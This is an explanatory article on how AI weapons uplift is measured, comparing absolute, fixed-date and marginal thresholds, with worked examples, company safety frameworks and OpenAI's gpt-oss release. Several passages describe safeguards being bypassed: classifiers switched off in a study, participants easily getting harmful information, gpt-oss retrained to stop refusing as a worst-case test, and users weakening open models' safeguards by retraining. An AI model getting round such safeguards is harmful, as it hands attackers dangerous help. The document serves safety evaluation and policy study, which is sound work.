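# Measuring AI weapons uplift against other available models: absolute and marginal thresholds

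## What uplift is compared with

In AI safety, uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to cause a given harm that comes from using an AI model. Most of the concern is about harms from biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory protocols, troubleshoot failed experiments and write attack code. Their developers and some governments therefore try to estimate how much the models would help someone with bad intentions, and they set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which extra precautions begin. Uplift is the difference between what a person could do with the model and what they could do without it, so any estimate depends on what the assessor assumes they could do without it.

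The comparison baseline is the set of tools and information that an assessor assumes a person has without the model. Suppose a visitor crosses an unfamiliar city in 40 minutes with a navigation app, 55 with a paper map and 90 with no map. A rival app would also get her there in 40. The first app saves her 50 minutes compared with no map, 15 compared with the paper map and none compared with the rival app.

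Some definitions of uplift include a baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the added ability to cause harm "beyond what conventional tools already enable". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes four inconsistent uses of the term. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute uses it for help to bad actors with real-world harmful tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus on weapons but gives no method. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has meant by it the change in a model's performance from one version to the next.

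### Capability and uplift

The weapons case that developers and researchers discuss most is a novice who tries to produce a known pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest public experiment, using a harmless virus as a stand-in, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned some to use the ordinary internet with language models blocked, and the rest to use the same internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models likely increased success on a typical task about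 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are compatible with modest help or none, and make a very large effect on such tasks unlikely.

Models of the same period scored well when tested alone. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. That result measures capability, which is what a model can do. Uplift is what a particular user can do with the model that they could not do before, so it also depends on the user's manual skill, patience and sense of what to ask. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an expert at an AI company says that someone who has never used such tools will show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use them.

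Results differed for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using some of the models' capability. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend separately measuring the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so neither result is an estimate for current systems.

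Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, U = (performance with AI) ÷ (performance without AI). If a person could not have done the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. A ratio can mislead when the starting level is low. An increase in success from 1 to 4 percent and an increase from 20 to 80 percent are both fourfold, but the first adds 3 successes per hundred attempts and the second adds 60. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point about risk, noting that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

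### The possible baselines

Experimenters have given their comparison groups different resources. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described some studies that allowed only basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others that provided human experts or alternative software. Six baselines come up most often in decisions about a model's release.

| Baseline | What the person has without the model | Does it move? |
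|---|---|---|
| No AI | Books, journals, ordinary software, perhaps human advice | Slowly, as other tools improve |
| Internet search only | The open web, with language models blocked | Slowly, unless AI answers inside search engines count |
| A past year's tools | Whatever existed in, say, 2021 or 2023 | No |
| The developer's previous model | The last version from the same company | With each of that company's releases |
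| A rival's model | A comparable system from another company, with its safeguards | With each of the rival's releases |
| The best open-weight model | The strongest model that anyone can download | Upward only, since nobody can recall the old ones |

Internet search is the usual baseline in studies of chemical, biological and cyber risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Keeping AI out of that baseline takes some effort. Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group turn off the AI summaries in Google's results. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on both the device and the network, and four people in the internet group still reported occasional use of AI tools. Outside such studies, few people now search the web without encountering AI. The comparison can still show what AI as a whole has added, but it cannot isolate the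 contribution of a single new model. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants several companies' models at once, so the figure of 4.16 applies to all of them together, and any one of them might have added almost nothing to the rest.

A developer can easily test its own previous model because it has full access to it, but testing a rival's model is much harder. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may keep details of their safeguards confidential, and that an outsider who watches how a model behaves may not see all of the protections around it. Public claims about a rival's capability may also be incomplete or exaggerated.

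*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether a baseline of "existing AI" should include a company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. The choice could determine the result for a company that already has the strongest model on the market, because its new model may add little compared with its last one but a great deal compared with competitors' models.

### Baselines that stay put and baselines that move

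Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide possible baselines into two groups. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming a world with only 2023-level technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which type of baseline applied. They worry that a shift to post-AI baselines would let risk accumulate across models.

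The label "pre-AI" is loose, since ChatGPT was already public in 2023. A baseline with this label is a fixed-date baseline, meaning that it stays set at a stated year. A moving baseline consists of the best tools available on the day of the assessment, including other AI models.

Two kinds of threshold correspond to this difference. An absolute threshold limits what a model may enable, whatever other models can do. A marginal threshold limits how much a model may add to what a moving baseline already provides. A threshold that uses a fixed-date baseline works much more like an absolute threshold, even though it also involves a comparison.

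Let *p* be the chance that a novice succeeds with the model, *b* the chance without it, and *d* the largest increase that a rule permits. The model crosses the threshold when

*p* − *b* > *d*, which is the same as *p* > *b* + *d*.

Suppose novices using the tools of 2021 succeed 10 percent of the time, and the rule permits an increase of 15 percentage points. A model then crosses the threshold when novices who use it succeed more than 25 percent of the time. That limit is fixed because the tools people had in 2021 can't change, so the rule could simply state the number without the comparison. With a moving baseline, the limit rises as the available tools improve. If the best tools available today already bring novices to 30 percent, the limit is 45 percent, and if next year's tools bring them to 50 percent, it rises to 65 percent.

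Policy documents often blur this distinction. Williams and colleagues use "marginal risk" for a difference from any baseline, including the models of 2023, and contrast it with absolute risk, the total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) instead contrasts "marginal risk assessments", which follow the changing ecosystem, with "static historical standards" set at one point in time. Two companies could therefore both commit to assessing marginal risk and reach opposite findings about the same model.

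A fixed-date baseline is nearly equivalent to an absolute threshold, but it requires testers to know or reconstruct how people performed with the old tools. This gets harder as search engines change and participants become used to AI. An absolute threshold requires only a description of the outcome, with no comparison group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains both forms. Its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to novices relative to the "tools available in 2021", whereas the top tier has no baseline and covers any model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

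Both forms are also open to the Frontier Model Forum's objection that threats change over time for reasons that sometimes have nothing to do with AI. If cheaper laboratory kits made novices more successful, *p* would rise toward a 25 percent limit without any improvement in the model.

### What is available to an attacker

A moving baseline requires a judgement about which tools an attacker could really use, which depends partly on how developers release their models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces) and run or modify the model. People can access a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use, block accounts or withdraw the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* stresses that a provider can roll back a closed model very quickly, but nobody can effectively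 make an open-weight model unavailable after its release.

Safeguards are measures to prevent a model's misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and protection against theft. How much of a closed model's capability belongs in the baseline depends on them. A powerful model adds little to an attacker's options, however high its test scores, if the company guards it well and offers it only to vetted laboratories, but it adds a good deal if the company offers it to everyone behind weak filters. Safeguards matter much less for an open-weight model, because users can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing.

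Safeguards on closed models can also fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to both legitimate and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. These are self-reports about models from 2025, but they are a reason to treat availability as a matter of degree. An assessor who assumes that every safeguard holds will set the baseline too low, while ignoring safeguards will set it too high and make each new model look less harmful than it is.

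The safeguards on the model under assessment also affect the comparison. Hong and colleagues ran their trial without safety classifiers, so they measured what the models could give a novice, which may be more than an attacker would get from the public service. If a developer tests its own model with filters on and compares the result with that of a rival's model with filters off, the difference may partly reflect the filters rather than the models' capabilities.

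### What crossing a threshold triggers

Crossing a threshold can lead to more tests, stronger safeguards, or a halt in release or development. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that most companies follow in some form. A model reaches an "enabling capability threshold" when it could contribute to extreme harm if released without additional protection. The company then assesses the model more closely and strengthens its safeguards. A later threshold determines whether the model, with those safeguards, is acceptable to deploy or train further.

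OpenAI has two such levels in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. It does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. This evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face made OpenAI's work on monitoring and containment throughout training more urgent.

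The choice of baseline matters differently depending on what crossing the threshold triggers. If it triggers further tests, the threshold can be strict and fixed, since a false alarm wastes only some money and a few weeks. If it triggers safeguards, other models become relevant, because filters on one closed model may protect few people if an attacker can download an equally capable one. A ban is the most drastic consequence because it ends all the model's legitimate uses, so it matters a great deal how much harm the ban would prevent. Open-weight release is a special case because a developer who finds the threshold was wrong cannot add safeguards to copies already downloaded.

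A company can reasonably use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide what to do about it. Anthropic did so in the policy that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in mid-2025. Under that policy, Anthropic first assessed risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection.

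## How a finding can reverse although the model has not changed

A finding about uplift depends on what people can do with the model, what they could do without it, and the limit set by a rule. If an assessor repeats the work on the same model a year later, any of these may have changed. The example below shows how such a change can reverse the finding, using invented numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

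Write *p*(*m*) for the chance that a team of novices succeeds in making a weapon when it has model *m* and ordinary tools. Three tests could then decide whether *m* is too dangerous:

- Absolute test: *m* fails if *p*(*m*) is above 6 percent.
- Fixed-date test: *m* fails if *p*(*m*) − *p*(best tools of 2023) is above 2 percentage points.
- Marginal test: *m* fails if max(0, *p*(*m*) − *p*(best other tools available today)) is above 2 percentage points.

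The expression max(0, *x*) means *x* or zero, whichever is larger. The marginal test needs this floor because a team that already has a better tool loses nothing when a weaker one is released, so the weaker model's uplift is zero rather than negative.

Suppose the best tools of 2023 gave the team a 2 percent chance. The fixed-date test then amounts to a cap of 4 percent. The example sets this cap apart from the 6 percent cap only so that the two tests can disagree.

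### Uplift that disappears

A company finishes model A while the best available tools are still no better than those of 2023. Model A gives the team a 5 percent chance, 3 percentage points more than those tools do. It fails the fixed-date and marginal tests but passes the absolute test, and the company holds it back.

Some months later another developer publishes an open-weight model that gives 6 percent. The first company tests A again and gets 5 percent, as before. The fixed-date test still shows an increase of 3 points, and A still fails it. On the marginal test, A now adds max(0, 5 − 6) = 0 points and passes.

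Both marginal findings are correct. Releasing A at the earlier date would have raised the team's best chance from 2 to 5 percent, and releasing it at the later date leaves that chance at 6 percent. Someone who saw only the two verdicts might conclude that A had become safer, when in fact A is the same and the world around it has become more dangerous. (The harm done could still rise after a release that adds nothing on this measure, for instance if A reaches people who would never have found the other model.)

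The open-weight model added 4 points when it came out, so it would have failed the marginal test itself. Its developer either had no rule requiring that test or ignored it. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a weakness of marginal assessment, since an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for all the others.

A rule that doesn't mention uplift can also give a different result for an unchanged model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. A developer who waited a year to publish a finished model could then have to do much less testing than if it had published on the day training ended, because the closed models would have improved in the meantime.

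### Small steps

Now suppose that five models come out one after another, each slightly more useful to the novice team than the last.

| Release | Chance of success | Added to the best available | Added to the tools of 2023 | Marginal test | Fixed-date test | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 5% | 1.5 points | 3 points | Pass | Fail | Pass |
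| Third | 6.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fourth | 8% | 1.5 points | 6 points | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fifth | 9.5% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All five releases pass the marginal test, yet after the fifth the team's chance is nearly five times what it was in 2023. The fixed-date test would have stopped the second release, and the absolute test would have stopped the third. A single model that raised the team's chance from 2 to 9.5 percent in one step would have failed all three tests.

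Each developer's report in this example would contain the figure 1.5, but the figure 7.5 would appear only if someone made the comparison with 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the concern that, as baselines shift, risk may rise across the whole field without anyone detecting it. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal comparisons.

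The speed of the build-up depends on how the rule states the permitted increase. If each release may add up to *d* points, then after *n* releases the chance of success can reach

*b* + *nd*,

where *b* is the chance at the start. With *b* = 2 percent and *d* = 2 points, five releases can bring it to 12 percent and eight to 18 percent. If the rule instead allows each release to multiply the chance by a factor *r*, the limit is

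*b* × *r*ⁿ.

With *r* = 1.5, five releases can bring the chance to about 15 percent and eight to about 51 percent. This is another reason to state permitted increases in percentage points, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends for other reasons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that risk can grow exponentially when existing models are the baseline. In this example, it does so under the multiplying rule, but under the other rule only if the number of releases per year also grows exponentially.

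The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that developers can pass a marginal test by "moving at the same pace, but taking smaller steps". It considers limiting the rate at which each developer may increase risk, but the increases from several developers add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, the post argues, the total increase is 10 percent.

For the kind of uplift in this example, that figure is an upper bound. If ten companies release equally capable models on the same day, each 1 point above the old baseline, the team's best chance rises by 1 point. It rises by 10 points only if each company's model adds 1 point to the level reached by the one before. According to the post itself, adding up the companies' shares overstates the total where their risks overlap. Even so, a limit on the rate would work only if someone tracked the combined total for all developers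 and decided who could use the month's allowance.

### The order of release

The third model in the table gives the team a 6.5 percent chance. It passes the marginal test because a model that gives 5 percent is already available, so it adds only 1.5 points. If its developer had released it first, it would have added 4.5 points to the 2 percent baseline and failed. The team's best chance after its release is 6.5 percent in both cases. The model fails the absolute and fixed-date tests regardless of release order.

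The marginal test accounts for the whole increase of 4.5 points in any order of release, because the zero floor keeps weaker models released later from counting as reductions. If the first three models come out in ascending order of strength, each adds 1.5 points. If the strongest comes out first, it adds 4.5 points and the other two add 0. The order changes only how the increase is divided among the developers, but a rule that judges each release separately depends entirely on that division.

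A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gives a starker example, about losing control of an extremely capable AI rather than about weapons. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building such a system, and whichever builds it first has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 89.28 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, the first adds 72 points and the second 14.4. Because the developers are identical, each could truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points to the risk from the other two.

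Companies can also exploit this dependence on order. A company with a 6.5 percent model can wait for its rivals to reach 5 percent. If its own earlier models count as part of the baseline, it can instead publish a 3.5 percent version and then a 5 percent version first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects judging an open-weight release by comparison with the developer's previous one, calling this a "slippery slope". Excluding a company's own models from its baseline would stop it from raising that baseline alone, but two companies releasing models in turn could still raise it for each other, even unintentionally.

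The date of an assessment mattered in at least one real decision. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Because nobody can do much about misuse after such a release, OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology. It retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. It then compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

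OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. gpt-oss was clearly better than its competitors on one test, a new one of laboratory troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and this finding contributed to the decision to go ahead.

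More models became available for comparison while this work was under way. The non-profit SecureBio helped to run a separate set of biology tests, on which the retrained gpt-oss scored on average about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. Those tests did not cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio's analysis was complete. If OpenAI had decided before their release, DeepSeek's model would have been the only one of the three available for comparison, and gpt-oss might have appeared to add more to what existing models could do. OpenAI also had a reason to release gpt-oss that did not depend on other open-weight models, since its safety advisers judged that even the retrained model was below the company's High level.

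### How a "safe" finding expires

So far every reversal has been in the model's favour, but a pass can also turn into a failure. Suppose an assessor clears model A, which gives novices a 5 percent chance of success, because another available model gives them a 6 percent chance. The assessor has found that A adds nothing, not that it is safe. If the record contains only the word "pass", other people may take it to mean "safe", and might even clear a further model because it is no more capable than A.

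The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has a rule against that kind of chain. The rule is in the code's safety chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer skip some work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code appeared, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses this status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. A company can therefore acquire new obligations for an unchanged model because of new information about a different one.

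#### The baseline falls

Suppose the 6 percent model, model B, is closed. After an incident, its developer withdraws it or adds filters so effective that novices do no better with it than with the tools of 2023. The best other tools available now give 2 percent again, so A's marginal uplift returns to 3 points and A fails.

Withdrawing B improves safety, but while A stays available, it lowers the novices' best chance of success only from 6 percent to 5. Most of the possible improvement now depends on A's developer, who may not know that the earlier finding no longer holds.

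While both models are on the market, each passes the marginal test because the other is available. A adds nothing to B, and B adds only 1 point to A. If both companies withdrew their models and later wanted to bring them back, the first to return would fail, because A would add 3 points and B would add 4. The marginal test can therefore approve two models that are on the market together, even though the first would have failed if they had been released one after the other.

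An open-weight model limits how far the baseline can fall, because no one can recall the copies. If an open-weight model gives 4 percent, withdrawing B lowers the baseline only to 4 percent, so A adds 1 point and still passes. The baseline can fall by at most the gap between the best closed model that attackers can use and the best open-weight one, and that gap shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

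One exemption in the EU code relies on such a baseline. Developers need not follow the code's security requirements for a model less capable than at least one model the public can download. The exemption could formally lapse if the downloadable model disappeared from public sites, even though anyone who had kept a copy could still use it.

#### The model becomes more useful

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves results on biology risk tests. People can add such tools to a model long after its release. Suppose that a year after A's assessment someone publishes a free program that lets A search the web and check its own work, and that the novices' chance with A rises from 5 to 9 percent. A's parameters have not changed, but it now fails the absolute test. It also fails both marginal tests, because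 it exceeds the 2023 baseline by 7 points and the 6 percent model by 3.

If the program helps the 6 percent model just as much, raising novices' chance of success with it to 10 percent, A still adds nothing and passes the marginal test. The marginal test on A therefore does not detect that the best chance available to novices has risen from 6 to 10 percent.

Extra resources do not always improve a model's results. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores on two biology tests did not improve. Retraining changes the parameters and in effect produces a new model, but users can retrain open-weight models without the original developer's involvement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more feasible if users can get around its safeguards,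 which further training can weaken. It argues that a comparison on the day of release therefore cannot establish how much harm will follow.

#### The danger level changes

A regulator may decide that the 6 percent cap is too high, perhaps because new evidence suggests that an attack would kill more people than experts assumed. The Frontier Model Forum also expects companies to revise their thresholds as society's tolerance for risk changes. If the cap falls to 4 percent, A, at 5 percent, fails the absolute test.

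Tightening the marginal test has no effect on A while the 6 percent model is available, because A adds zero points and so passes even if the permitted increase is zero. A regulator who now considers 5 percent intolerable would therefore need a different kind of test.

Defences can move a finding in the opposite direction. *International AI Safety Report* suggests that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Its successor, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists screening DNA orders as one possible measure. If screening halved every team's chance of success, that chance would be 2.5 percent with A and 1 percent with the tools of 2023. A would then add 1.5 points and pass the fixed-date test it had failed. The 2026 report also notes little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI risks, so an assessor who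 relied on them now would be making an assumption.

#### Noticing the change

The EU code requires a developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. The developer must also update its report when it has reason to believe the case has been seriously undermined. The code's examples include the model gaining access to new tools or using more computing power while running.

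A developer must also submit an updated report on its most capable models every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. Withdrawing a rival model changes none of these, so the developer could skip the update and miss a fall in the baseline. It would have to catch the fall another way, for example by listing the rival model's continued availability as a condition of its finding.

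Even a prompt reassessment is of limited use if A is an open-weight model, since its developer can only stop distributing further copies.

The table shows how each change can affect the verdict on a model whose developer has left it alone.

| Change | What moves | Absolute test | Fixed-date test | Marginal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger rival or open-weight model appears | Moving baseline, up | No effect | No effect | A failure can become a pass |
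| A rival withdraws a closed model or guards it better | Moving baseline, down | No effect | No effect | A pass can become a failure |
| New tools or retraining by users make this model more useful | Chance of success with the model, up | A pass can become a failure | A pass can become a failure | A pass can become a failure |
| New tools add the same number of points to every current model | Chance of success with the model and moving baseline, up together | A pass can become a failure | A pass can become a failure | No effect |
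| Better defences make all attackers less successful | Every chance of success, down | A failure can become a pass | A failure can become a pass | A failure can become a pass |
| A regulator or company lowers the limit | Danger level | A pass can become a failure | A pass can become a failure | A pass can become a failure, unless the model adds nothing |

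## The case for comparing with what is already available

Supporters of a moving baseline can accept the reversals in the previous section as correct. They argue that a restriction takes a useful tool away from people who would have used it well, so only the harm it prevents can justify it. If an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, withholding another prevents little harm, while legitimate users still lose its benefits. Supporters conclude that an assessor should compare a model with whatever is available on the day of the decision.

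### Harm prevented and benefits lost

Suppose that *N* teams will try to make a weapon over some period, and that each success does an amount of harm *L*. As before, *p* and *b* are the chances of success with the model and without it. A restriction is worthwhile if

*N* × max(0, *p* − *b*) × *L* > *B*,

where *B* is the benefit that legitimate users lose, in the same units as *L*.

Model A from the previous section gives a team a 5 percent chance of a successful attack. If 20 teams try over ten years and the best other tools would give each a 2 percent chance, withholding A prevents 0.6 successful attacks on average. Once an open-weight model gives teams a 6 percent chance, withholding A prevents none.

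This reasoning can be strict. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, a model that adds only a tenth of a percentage point would cause 2,000 deaths on average over the ten years (20 × 0.001 × 100,000), and few benefits would outweigh that. But if the model adds exactly zero, the severity of an attack makes no difference. It therefore matters whether an assessor who reports no uplift has found zero or only an effect too small for the tests to detect.

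The benefits of a model also have to be measured against what is already available. If attackers can switch to another model when one is withheld, so can hospitals and universities, which then lose only the difference in value between the two. Supporters of this comparison can reply that two models equally useful to a weapon-maker may differ greatly in other respects. The smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss runs on computers with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger version nearly matches o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of health questions. OpenAI suggests in its model card that open models may be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy can limit what people use.

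*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list of benefits. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so confidential data stays with them, and they can adapt the model to languages or tasks its developer neglected. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Open release also spreads decisions about acceptable model behaviour beyond a few companies.

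Figures for these benefits are scarce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, a 98 percent increase in a year. It relies on studies of open science and open-source software for economic value, because few studies cover open-weight AI. *B* is therefore at least as hard to estimate as the harm.

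Other fields use similar comparisons. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They also note that one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do so. In both cases, regulators have had a chance to control the existing level of danger, but the most dangerous AI model on the market may have been released without any authority's approval. A new open-weight model also adds to those already in circulation, while a new train often replaces an old one.

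### The framework of 2024

In 2023 an executive order by President Biden required the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, while that work was under way. The 25 authors came from universities and civil society groups, and also from companies with a stake in open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. For any given misuse, they proposed six steps:

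1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences or adapt old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

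The third and fifth steps cover defenses, which a simple comparison of models leaves out. For instance, an open model might write convincing fraudulent emails, but email filters may catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two examples and reached opposite results. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Other tools had long been available to attackers, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no successful attack that used an open model. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could run the adapted models on a laptop or phone, and there were already victims.

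Even for images, the paper considered it infeasible by then to stop the spread of the general models, and did not recommend trying. It favored action against the specially adapted versions and against distribution of the images. Here, proponents of the argument from availability fully accept that the harm is real, and they look for a point where intervention can still prevent some of it.

The paper also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. It stressed that these six could still be correct but were not enough on their own to demonstrate increased risk. It cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information relevant to biological weapons.

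A lack of evidence for marginal risk does not show that there is none. The six steps do not settle whether restrictions or irreversible releases need proof, so people who disagree about this can take the same gaps in the evidence as a reason to permit release or a reason to wait.

The findings also date quickly. The low rating for vulnerability searches depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. OpenAI's preliminary evidence in 2026 that its model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks is a good reason to redo that assessment. The early biology studies also predate the fourfold gain in novices' accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. These developments are a reason not to quote the 2024 results as current, but they don't undermine the framework, which allows for marginal risk to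 change with models and defences.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework was not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing marginal benefits against marginal risks, it covers only kinds of harm that people have already thought of, and it cannot make companies coordinate.

#### What followed

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered the required report in July 2024. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights at that time, but collect evidence so that it could act later if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the US federal government then had voluntary guidelines but no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models.

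Later authors have mostly kept the concept of marginal risk but questioned the baseline. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's two lead authors, later helped write the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which called for setting a stable level of tolerable risk before relying on marginal comparisons. Williams and colleagues consider marginal assessment sensible in general but object to using competitors' models as the baseline. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights only after showing that they can manage the risks.

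A narrower version of the argument entered California legislation through SB 53, a bill on the most advanced models. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an exemption for risks from information that a model outputs in substantially the same form as a publicly available source. The exemption would cover a model that repeats a textbook, but not obviously one that works out why a particular experiment failed, even if a rival's model could do the same.

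### How companies wrote it down

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety policy in February 2025, following commitments that AI companies made the previous May. All three policies included some comparison with what was already available, but differed in how much depended on it.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) made the comparison central. It listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and described "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. A model was "high" if it gave significant uplift without fully enabling a scenario, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk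 to "moderate". Meta could release a model that gave no significant uplift.

It is unclear how Meta applied these tests in practice. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against the framework, which did not require Meta to publish one.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gave the comparison a smaller role. Testers first measured a model's capabilities, then made a "holistic" assessment that considered safeguards, social factors and what the model added to available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". The test results and this assessment informed a rating from low to critical. Executives then had to consider whether the model's marginal benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

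Microsoft's February 2026 version keeps the reference to open-weight models. However, the test results and outside factors now "may also inform" the rating, whereas under the 2025 wording they did inform it. The new wording seems to leave assessors freer to disregard the comparison, although Microsoft may not have intended a change.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* applies to models that could give attackers material uplift beyond what published research or "existing tools" already offer, and its example of such a tool is internet search. The baseline rises with each new model release if "existing tools" include other companies' models, but moves much more slowly if the phrase covers only tools like internet search. Williams and colleagues think the phrase might include other models, and Amazon does not appear to have published a newer version that clarifies this.

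### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented case of a company using this kind of argument. OpenAI asked whether attackers could retrain the larger version to reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. A yes to the first question would have meant the model was dangerous by OpenAI's own standard, whatever other open models could do. The answer to the second depended on those other models, so it could change as they improved.

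Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with other models extra weight because a developer cannot undo an open-weight release. This favours caution, since a mistake would be permanent. But it can also support releasing the model, because nobody can recall the older open models either, and whatever they offer an attacker will remain available even if OpenAI withholds its own.

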